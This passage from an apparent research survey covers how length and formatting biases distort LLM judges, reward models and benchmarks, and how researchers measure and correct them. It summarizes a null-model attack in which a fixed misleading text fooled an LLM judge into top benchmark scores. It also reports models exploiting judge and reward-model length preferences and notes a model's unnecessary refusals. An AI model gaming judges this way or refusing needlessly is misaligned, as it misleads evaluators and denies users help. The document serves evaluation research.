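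The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer responses.

Better agreement with Chatbot Arena probably means that the judge gave length more weight than people did. It doesn't prove that length should count for nothing, because Arena's voters like longer responses too.

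### The null model

A null model returns the same text for every prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built one with a text they designed to mislead the judge. It answered none of the instructions, yet it scored higher than the best verified entry on all three benchmarks they tried. One of these, MT-Bench, has the judge score each response from 1 to 10.

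| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified entry, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model won with a short response, which averaged 205 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 662 for the best verified entry. Length control raised its AlpacaEval score by almost ten points because the regression compensated for the short text. Correcting for length protects a benchmark only against length bias, and it can reward a short response that wins for some other bad reason.

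These results are for a single judge, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, and current judges may be harder to fool. Most other fixed texts that Zheng and colleagues tried won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge did not favor fixed texts in general.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 the group that ran Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for formatting. For each feature f, the regression uses the relative difference between the two responses,

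(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

and then rescales it so that the features are comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 counts as a small one (0.02). The log-odds that A wins become

β(A) − β(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄,

where the z values are the rescaled differences and the g values measure their effects. The adjusted ranking uses only the β values.

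| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that between equally strong models, a response one unit ahead on length wins 56% of the time. A one-unit lead on each of lists, headings and bold text raises the chance only to 52%. The coefficient for lists more than triples if length is left out of the regression, because longer responses tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length.

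These figures help explain why the rule "choose the longer response" matched 59.8% of the Arena votes that Frick and colleagues tested. If one unit is a standard deviation and length differences follow a bell curve, the longer response should win only about 55% of contests between equally strong models. The comparison is rough because Frick and colleagues used a different sample of votes. But the rule probably succeeded partly because stronger models wrote longer responses, so that length partly indicated which model had written each one.

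A modest effect on each vote can still change the ranking a lot:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

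Five models shared sixth place in the original ranking, so a small change in score could move a model past several others. Arena now reports the range of ranks that each model's confidence interval allows, which makes such near-ties easier to see.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it two, even though length has the largest coefficient. The size of a model's adjustment also depends on how much its style differs from its opponents' style, and Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than most of them.

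The adjusted ranking also still reflects other habits that affect votes. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article from the newsletter Interconnects, compared GPT-4o-mini's responses with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It noted that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Adjusting for headings and lists doesn't remove the effect of refusals, and an unnecessary refusal is a fair reason to vote against a model.

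### What Arena does now

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to also count emojis and classify each response's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. This version has the same weakness as the original because, as Arena acknowledges, a positive tone may accompany a better answer.

In August 2025 LMArena stopped using style control by default on its leaderboard for models that search the web. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, so the site went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied the difference. A style coefficient estimated from one kind of request evidently may not hold for another.

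Arena's main change in 2026 addressed biases other than style. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model conversations into contests between two models, and in May it started counting the votes from them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in these contests voters favoured the response on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The changelog records no change to the style features between then and late October.

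Arena has also kept publishing style-controlled scores for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti pointed out that a 2026 Gemini model was missing from the dataset, and the maintainer updated it by hand.

### How reward models learn to prefer length

Reward models pick up the preference for longer responses from their training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements by Singhal and colleagues showing that the chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of training pairs, depending on the dataset, so always choosing the longer response would be right that often.

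Reward models trained on such data develop a much stronger preference than the data contain. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 60% of pairs, and a reward model can learn only this pattern. The best fit scores the longer response higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% probability that it is chosen. But a developer who uses the model to pick the higher-scoring response will get the longer one every time.

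Reinforcement learning then pushes chatbots in the same direction. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward during this training came from longer responses. Training with a reward based only on length produced most of the improvement that training with a reward model did. Xin and colleagues got similar results on mathematics with length and format rewards, but a program could check whether their final answers were right. Singhal and colleagues measured improvement by preference, so it may partly reflect judges who also like longer responses.

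### RM-Bench: style against correctness

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can resist style. Each of its 1,327 prompts comes with a right and a wrong response, and a language model has rewritten each of them in plainer styles. This gives three versions of both: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

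- Easy: the right response is the more detailed or more formatted one.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong response is the more detailed or more formatted one.

On RM-Bench, a rule that always chooses the fancier style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. It would have to guess on Normal, so its overall score would be 50%, the same as chance. The same rule can score above chance on Chatbot Arena votes, so RM-Bench is a better test of whether a reward model relies on style.

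Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a widely used set of preferences. Its scores show how much the effect of style depends on the task:

| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Harmful request, should refuse | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Harmless request, should answer | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
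| Overall | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

On mathematics, the reward model scores the wrong solution higher 79% of the time when that solution has the fancier style. When both solutions have the same style, it ranks the correct one higher not much more often than chance, so correctness has little effect on its scores. On harmful requests, where it ranks the right response higher almost every time, style hardly matters. Length and formatting seem to have the most influence where the reward model is worst at judging content.

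Better training can largely remove the problem. Wang and colleagues reproduce published scores for one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The model scores 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard. Style can't help on Normal, so the model must be better at judging content as well as less dependent on style.

### Training the bias out

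Collecting millions of new preferences is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more from existing data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM that targets several shortcuts at once. It measures the length and variety of words in each response and has GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. During training, it adds a penalty proportional to

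Σ corr(reward, feature j)²,

where the correlation is taken over a batch of responses. The penalty is zero if the reward is uncorrelated with every feature. A second part of the method demands a larger lead for the chosen response when both responses have similar features, so the model has to learn more from pairs that the shortcuts can't separate.

PRISM averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, just ahead of 70.1% for the best of the other models listed. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM's rewards were almost uncorrelated with length, tone or sycophancy.

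However, PRISM scored 90.6% on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and only 46.9% on the Hard ones, barely above the runner-up's 46.6%. PRISM still usually scores the wrong response higher when that response has the fancier style. One possible reason is that the reported correlation covers responses to many prompts, and differences between prompts can hide a preference for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Another is that none of PRISM's features counts headings, lists or bold text.

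Wang and colleagues instead changed how much each existing training pair counts. Their method, patterning, starts from an ordinary trained reward model and samples many slightly altered copies that still fit the training data. It then checks how the loss (a measure of error) on each training pair varies with the loss on RM-Bench across those copies. The resulting quantity, the pair's susceptibility, is

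−Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L),

where φ is the loss on part of RM-Bench, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. If the value is negative, giving the pair more weight should reduce the RM-Bench loss. From these values the researchers calculated a set of weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and then trained a new model with them. A few pairs, about 5%, got negative weights, so the researchers swapped their chosen and rejected responses.

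They tried one version that aimed only at the three overall scores and another with separate targets for each type of prompt. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

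The first version gained 14 points on Hard and lost 14 on Easy. Its score on Normal, where style doesn't help, did not improve. The model relied less on style but was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, unlike the Skywork model trained on new data. The researchers also used RM-Bench to set the weights and looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test of the method.

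Length explains only part of what the weights do. Wang and colleagues trained another model with weights based solely on how many more words the chosen response had than the rejected one. This length-only baseline raised the Hard score to 72.0% but cut the Easy score to 46.3%, so the model now favoured shorter responses. Its RewardBench 2 score fell from 74.0% to 64.6% in a single run. The comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage because the researchers set its strength by a formula and did not tune it. They acknowledge that a weaker weighting might work much better.

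### Is length part of quality?

Longer responses are sometimes better, so adjusting for length may remove real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a response that works through the problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right. A regression on votes can't separate the two effects.

Suppose a model writes responses as long as the baseline's on half of the instructions and wins 50% of the time. On the other half, it adds a worked explanation, which makes its responses longer, and wins 70%. Its raw win rate is 60%, but a regression that includes length attributes the whole advantage to length and lowers the win rate to 50%. This correction is right if voters simply liked long responses, but it removes a real lead if they preferred the longer responses because the explanations were useful, and the votes would be the same in either case.

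RM-Bench separates the two possibilities better because its labels don't depend on anyone's taste. Unit tests and known answers determine which programming and mathematics solutions are right, regardless of formatting. When a reward model chooses the wrong but better-formatted solution in 79% of the mathematics pairs, its preference for style is plainly an error.

But for some RM-Bench prompts, the longer response is usually the right one. These prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right response is a full answer, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. With the three-target weights, accuracy on the Easy pairs of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

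Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy recovered to 83.0%, and the improvement on Hard pairs remained. The bias against length had taught the model to undervalue helpful answers, and restoring the weights corrected much of this without bringing back the preference for style.

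PRISM may be open to a similar criticism. It measures features that include GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, and it penalises any correlation between the reward and the features it targets. If it targets helpfulness, it penalises a reward model for rewarding something users want.

People and LLM judges also make mistakes about style, so their preferences alone can't settle the question. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a separate study of LLM judges, found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

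Whether to adjust a ranking for length and formatting therefore depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot for the general public may want to know which responses people prefer, with length and layout included. But anyone who cites the ranking as evidence of knowledge or reasoning needs to know how much of a model's position comes from style.

An experiment could measure the effect of length more directly than a regression. Researchers could take one response, rewrite it at several lengths with the same facts and reasoning, and randomly choose which version each voter sees. Any difference in votes would then come from the length, not from the quality of the model. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

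## If a heuristic matches the verifier, which of them is at fault?

Matching scores alone can't show whether the benchmark or the verifier is at fault, and sometimes neither is. There are four possible explanations:

- The benchmark leaks. Its creators collected right and wrong answers in ways that made them look different.
- The verifier has learned the same cue as the heuristic, so its score will fall wherever the cue is missing.
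- The cue carries real information, as length does when a model writes more because it is stuck.
- The test is too small, or too close to its ceiling, to show a difference that exists.

More than one can be true at once. A verifier trained on a leaky benchmark, for instance, will probably learn the leak.

### Two hundred answers

Suppose a benchmark has 100 short answers, 80 of them correct, and 100 long answers, 20 of them correct. A rule that accepts short answers and rejects long ones scores 80%. A verifier that reads the content and judges every kind of answer with 80% accuracy also scores 80%. So does a verifier that learned only the length rule.

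To tell these systems apart, remove 60 of the right short answers and 60 of the wrong long ones at random, so that half of each group is right:

| System | Original 200 answers | Rebalanced 80 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 80% | 50% |
| Verifier that learned length | 80% | 50% |
| Verifier that reads the content | 80% | 80% |

Rebalancing shows which verifier depends on length, but not whether length is a fair clue to correctness. If one person wrote the right answers and a wordier person wrote the wrong ones, the link between length and correctness is an accident that will disappear in use. But if all 200 answers came from one model and a reliable grader labelled them, a developer using that model will see the same mix of answers, and the length rule would be right 80% of the time.

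Length can be informative even when the grading is fair. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight models answer each problem eight times and graded the final answers by exact match, which has no bias against long responses. Output length predicted correctness with AUCs from 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Biased labels can't explain the mathematics result. However, length also varies with the difficulty of the problem, so some of the information is about the question rather than the answer.

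### Comparing answers of similar length

Rebalancing the example discards 60% of the data, whereas computing the AUC separately within bands of similar length uses every answer. The length rule gives all the short answers the same score, so its AUC among them is 0.5, while the verifier that scores the content still has an AUC of 0.8.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports this check for a detector called the Latent Critic. Within each of four equal groups of answers sorted by length, the detector's AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980. If length explained its success, the AUC should have been much lower within groups. The evidence is weaker for long answers because length still varies widely in the top group, from 174 to 854 characters. Among the longest tenth of answers, the AUC was 0.865, but that figure comes from only 31 answers. Grouping by length also doesn't control for other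 surface features, such as negation.

*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) calculates the highest AUC that any verifier could reach from one part of the input. Such a verifier must give the same score to all examples that are identical in that part, so the best it can do is rank the resulting groups by their share of right answers. In the example, 100 right and 100 wrong answers form 10,000 pairs. The right answer is short and the wrong one long in 6,400 pairs, and both have the same length in another 3,200, which count as half. The highest possible AUC from length alone is therefore (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

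Any verifier that scores clearly above 0.80 on those answers must therefore use something besides the split into short and long. The calculation is useful only for coarse features, because if nearly every answer has a different word count, nearly every answer forms its own group and the ceiling is close to 1.

### Combining length with the verifier

Another test is to fit a logistic regression on both length and the verifier's score, and compare it with each one alone on held-out answers. In the example, adding a verifier that learned only length to the length rule leaves the AUC at 0.80. Adding the verifier that reads the content raises it to 0.90, because that verifier and the length rule make different mistakes. They agree on 68% of the answers, and are right on 94% of those.

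The gain from combining the verifier with the length heuristic would not appear in accuracy, which stays at 80% because each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. A researcher who compared only accuracies could wrongly conclude that the verifier had learned nothing beyond length.

If adding length to a verifier doesn't help, either length is uninformative or the verifier already uses it. Testing length alone usually shows which. In Bouke's test on RAGTruth, length alone was barely better than chance, so adding it could not have helped the strong verifiers much.

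Some researchers instead subtract the part of a score that length predicts and check what is left. Althoubi did this with the number of hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "wait", in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count's AUC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after the subtraction, so it was apparently just another measure of length. In the models Hassid and colleagues tested, however, right answers usually contained fewer such words even among answers of similar length.

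Subtracting the average score for each length group can also make a good verifier look worse than it is. In the example, the verifier that reads the content accepts 68% of short answers and 32% of long ones because more of the short ones are right. Subtracting those averages from its scores lowers its pooled AUC from 0.80 to 0.70, although it never used length. A moderate fall in AUC is therefore weak evidence against a verifier, but a fall to chance, like the one Althoubi found, is hard to explain unless the score mostly reflected length.

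Holding correctness fixed avoids this problem. The same verifier's decisions have a correlation of 0.36 with length, which drops to zero after controlling for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies this check to a confidence score based on the answer's first token. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score's correlation with answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models, and between −0.02 and −0.04 after controlling for correctness. On TriviaQA, two of the three models still had correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 after the same control, so their scores were partly related to length for some reason other than correctness.

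### Detectors of machine-written text

All of these tests look for patterns in existing scores. Changing the form of a text while keeping its content shows more directly whether a system depends on the form. The edit must not change the correct label. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers did not fully meet this requirement, because some of the labels changed too.

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test on detectors that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The label is authorship instead of correctness, but the reasoning is the same. They examined ten sets of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews from six published sources. Their shortcut baseline is a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as word length, punctuation and line breaks, that don't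 depend on which words appear.

They measured it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts. They also tested four formatting features separately: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. To normalise a text, they replaced line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces and converted the quotation marks and dashes to plain ones. These are five of the ten sets:

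| Set | 27 features (macro-F1) | 27 features, normalised text (macro-F1) | Four formatting features (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 |

The arXiv sets leak the label because of how their creators collected the texts. The human abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came from an API as one unbroken block. In the SemEval set, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with 2% of the machine ones, so checking for a double space distinguishes human from machine abstracts with 99% accuracy. The COLING-2025 version fixed the double spaces, but 91% of its human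 abstracts contain line breaks, compared with only 26% of its machine ones.

Normalising barely changes the results on GPABench2 and CHEAT, where formatting is close to useless for detection. The baseline still does well on them because human and model texts differ in average word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this as a real difference in style that a detector may fairly use. The baseline's score alone therefore doesn't show whether it benefits from leakage, as it does on some sets, or from real information, as it does on others.

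### How far the detectors relied on line breaks

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then tested whether three public detectors, none of which had trained on these benchmarks, depended on the formatting. They took machine-written texts and gave them the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style typical of human texts in the same set, without changing a word. As a placebo, they also reformatted the same texts in the style typical of machine texts. Subtracting the placebo's effect removes any changes that come from reformatting in general. The results for the three arXiv sets were:

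| Detector | Correct decisions reversed, beyond placebo | Average fall in "machine" score, beyond placebo |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 42% to 58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 23% to 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 5% to 18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of decisions reversed, but that range matches the fall in the HC3 detector's score. The share reversed covers only texts that a detector originally caught. The HC3 detector caught just 32% to 44% of the machine-written abstracts, and those may be unusually sensitive to formatting. The average fall in score is the better measure because it covers every machine-written text. By that measure, RADAR, whose developers trained it against a paraphrasing program, hardly depended on formatting.

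IDMGSP provides a good check on the method because 24% of its machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of its human ones do. If line breaks make the HC3 detector more likely to label a text as human, the effect should reverse on this set, and it did. Reformatting machine texts in the machine style flipped 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the human style.

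The paper also compares the shortcut baseline with trained detectors on the benchmarks, and finds nearly identical scores in some cases. On the M4 abstracts, the 27-feature baseline scored 0.995 and RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, scored 0.996. On the SemEval abstracts, both scored 0.997. But after training on any of the three arXiv sets, RoBERTa scored 0.333 on each of the four sets without a formatting difference. A detector that gives every text the same label gets this score, which is the average of an F1 of 2/3 on one class and 0 on the other. The formatting in the arXiv sets revealed the labels, and RoBERTa had learned to rely on it.

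Normalising the text before training raised RoBERTa's average on those four sets from 0.333 to 0.652, but lowered its scores on the arXiv sets by an average of 0.225. Without normalising, DeBERTa scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv sets because its tokenizer discards line breaks, which left it unable to use the leak. Ranking the two detectors by their arXiv scores would therefore have been misleading.

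But poor transfer to new data doesn't prove a leak. Across the ten sets, the baseline's score predicted how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting (a rank correlation of 0.94), but not how badly newly trained detectors did elsewhere (−0.16). Informative cues can also transfer poorly. In Althoubi's experiment, the AUC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on other benchmarks than on MATH-500 for every model, and it usually fell more than the AUC of the other signals. A sharp fall shows that a system depends on something specific to its original data, and an edit like the reformatting above can then identify it.

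### Keeping the answers and changing the truth

The reverse experiment keeps the text of the answers fixed and changes which one is right. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) tested language models that judge which of two descriptions fits a video. For each pair of descriptions, Weng and Huang made two videos that began and ended with identical frames, such as videos of an object moving under shuffled cups. One description was right for the first video and the other for the second. A model that always prefers the longer or more confident description gets exactly one of the two videos right, so they counted only getting both right as a success. Guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

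When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on single videos was 49% to 53%, and they got both videos right in 2% to 9% of cases. They usually chose the same description for both. When they could write out their reasoning first, three of the four models succeeded in 70% to 100% of cases, and the fourth in 25%. A verifier that does no better than a shortcut under one set of instructions may therefore do much better under another. However, the videos were stylised, with each event labelled, and written reasoning brought no significant improvement on natural video.

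Weng and Huang also found that the kind of wrong answer in a test changes which verifier looks best. Some wrong descriptions denied that an event happened, while others kept the event and changed a detail. Choosing a verifier by its accuracy on the denials lowered accuracy by 8.9 points on the changed details, which are the mistakes models mostly make. The verifier may be good at rejecting denials, but the test poorly predicts how well it will work in use.

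### Ranking questions instead of answers

A heuristic and a verifier can also match because both have learned which questions are hard, which raises their pooled scores but not their scores within questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. That share is usually tiny. With 100 questions and equally many answers to each, it is about 1%.

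*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a confidence score called the logit gap had an AUC of 0.583 for answers to the same question and 0.801 for answers to different questions. The weak same-question result barely affected the pooled AUC, which was 0.799, because 99% of the pairs involved different questions.

The difference can be even larger for a trained probe. Bulut used 128 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model had attempted 256 times each, and reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the model's hidden states after four tokens. The probe's pooled AUC was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts to test, its AUC was 0.496, no better than chance. A score based only on how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded had a pooled AUC of 0.981. The probe had evidently learned something about the problems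 that did not help it tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem.

A benchmark with one answer per question has no pairs of answers to the same question, so λ is zero. The best option then is to build a baseline from the question alone and test whether the verifier improves on it.

### What happens when easy questions are removed

Many researchers check for this problem by dropping easy questions, but the results are harder to interpret. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, had a small chat model write 100 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. One of their scores was the likelihood of the whole solution, which favours short answers. Another was self-verification, in which the same model estimates the probability that its solution is correct. They computed the rank correlation between each score and correctness over all the solutions together, then repeated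 this without the problems that the model usually solved:

| Problems included | Likelihood | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| All | .493 | .474 |
| Solved less than 90% of the time | .301 | .312 |
| Solved less than 80% of the time | .236 | .274 |
| Solved less than half the time | .154 | .219 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the likelihood score's strength came from the easy problems, and that removing them left mostly its bias towards short answers. The likelihood correlation falls by 52% between the first and third rows, but the self-verification correlation, which has no built-in penalty for length, also falls by 42%. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from narrowing the range of difficulty, which would lower almost any pooled correlation. The likelihood score's particular weakness explains at most the extra 10 points.

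The figures in the table are also still pooled, so they compare solutions to different hard problems even with the easy problems removed. Only correlations within each problem hold the problem fixed. Cheng and colleagues report these for self-verification, and they averaged about .21, less than half the pooled .474.

Pooling can hide a signal as well as exaggerate one. In Wang and Li's chest X-ray study, answer length predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.782 when six models were pooled, but 0.908, 0.898 and 0.881 for three of them individually. One of the other models wrote short answers that were often wrong, which weakened the overall pattern. According to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026), pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods, so that the one with the higher overall AUC is worse on every part of the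 data.

### Selecting or solving

Some verifiers get their score without evaluating the candidate answers. A verifier that sees the question can solve it from scratch and pick the candidate that matches its own solution. The pipeline's accuracy would then measure how well the verifier solves problems rather than how well it checks other systems' work.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures this with a quantity called the Selection Increment:

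accuracy when choosing among the candidates − accuracy when answering without them.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions about long videos. A model wrote eight answers to each question, and a second model watched the video and chose one of the candidates. The second models were general models prompted to judge, not trained verifiers. On Video-Holmes, a benchmark with 1,837 questions, a majority vote over the eight answers was right about 59% of the time:

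| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing a candidate | Selection Increment | Margin over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest verifier has the largest increment because it had the most room to improve when given candidate answers. It still did worse than a vote, so a large increment doesn't make a verifier good. Muse Spark did better than the vote, but almost entirely because it could answer the questions itself. On another benchmark, TempCompass, it beat the vote by 7.9 points but was 1.1 points less accurate when choosing a candidate than when answering alone.

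A verifier sometimes outputs an option that none of the candidates chose, and most researchers count this as a successful selection if the option is right. The best margin on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule that credits only answers from the candidate pool, combined with a correction for testing several verifiers.

The weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, also had a shortcut of its own, which was to favor the first option. On EgoSchema, a benchmark with five options per question, it chose the first option 4.4 points more often than that option was correct when it saw 16 frames, and 8.0 points more often with 48 frames. The stronger verifiers stayed within 1.4 points. The bias appeared only when Phi-3.5-Vision replied with a bare letter instead of the requested format, which suggests that it relied on position only in those replies.

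### When the test can't show a difference

A heuristic may match a verifier only because the test is too small. In the example with 200 answers, the length rule and the verifier that reads the content disagree on 32% of answers, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.32 / 200), or 4 points. Equal scores on that test are compatible with a true gap of almost 8 points in either direction.

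A study can therefore fail to find a difference that exists. Bulut tested whether adding signals from the start of a model's reasoning improves a baseline that uses only the question. The AUC was 0.83 without the signals and 0.85 with them, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to 0.167. Bulut points out that this does not rule out a moderate improvement. To show that a verifier is no better than a heuristic, a researcher would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough answers for the whole interval to fall below that size.

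More data won't help if the heuristic and the verifier are both already at the ceiling. In *Selecting or Solving?*, no verifier beat the majority vote on the two answer pools where the vote was already right more than about 87% of the time, even though some of those verifiers beat it elsewhere.

The ceiling can also be far below 100%. On multiple-choice questions some right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output distinguishes them from wrong guesses. Althoubi works out the highest AUC that a score based on that output can reach. If the model's accuracy is a and the chance of guessing right is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the questions, and the ceiling is

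K / a + ½ × (1 − K) × c / a.

The first term covers right answers that the model knew, which a perfect score would rank above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which can only tie with the wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of four-option science questions, which gives a K of 18% and a ceiling of 0.735. Agreement between its samples had an AUC of 0.605, nearly halfway from chance to that ceiling. If length scored about the same on such a benchmark, the narrow range between chance and the ceiling would be part of the reason. A verifier with its own knowledge of science could exceed the ceiling, because it doesn't depend on the model's output to recognise a wrong answer.

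### When the heuristic fails

A shortcut baseline that scores close to chance doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, as the copy of SNLI with labels in place of premises showed. A premise-only classifier would have exposed that flaw, so Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a second version in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* whose flaw can't be found by testing either sentence alone. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A and B together mean entailment, A and F mean contradiction, and A and D mean neutral, with similar combinations for the other code words. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. A model that reads both sentences can look up the label from the code words without understanding either sentence.

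Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial example in the original SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 70.1% of the examples correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was about a boy crying. Children near cameras are usually smiling in the training data, so the classifier correctly predicted a contradiction, even though a boy can cry near a camera.

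## How can a benchmark be repaired so that the shortcut fails?

The easiest repair is to delete the items that make the shortcut work. The remaining items keep their checked labels. However, deletion removes only the cues that someone measured, and the smaller test may cover different material. Balancing the benchmark so that each cue appears equally often with right and wrong answers gives a stronger guarantee that the shortcut will fail, but it takes more work. Designers can also rewrite the answers and recheck whether they are correct, or stop showing answer options. All of these repairs change the benchmark, whereas the regression adjustments on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena change only the scores.

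### Pruning the worst pairs

Namjoo and colleagues followed their audit of TruthfulQA with a pruning method called Audit-Prune. It has five steps:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to the pairs still in the set.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces the overall difference between true and false answers.
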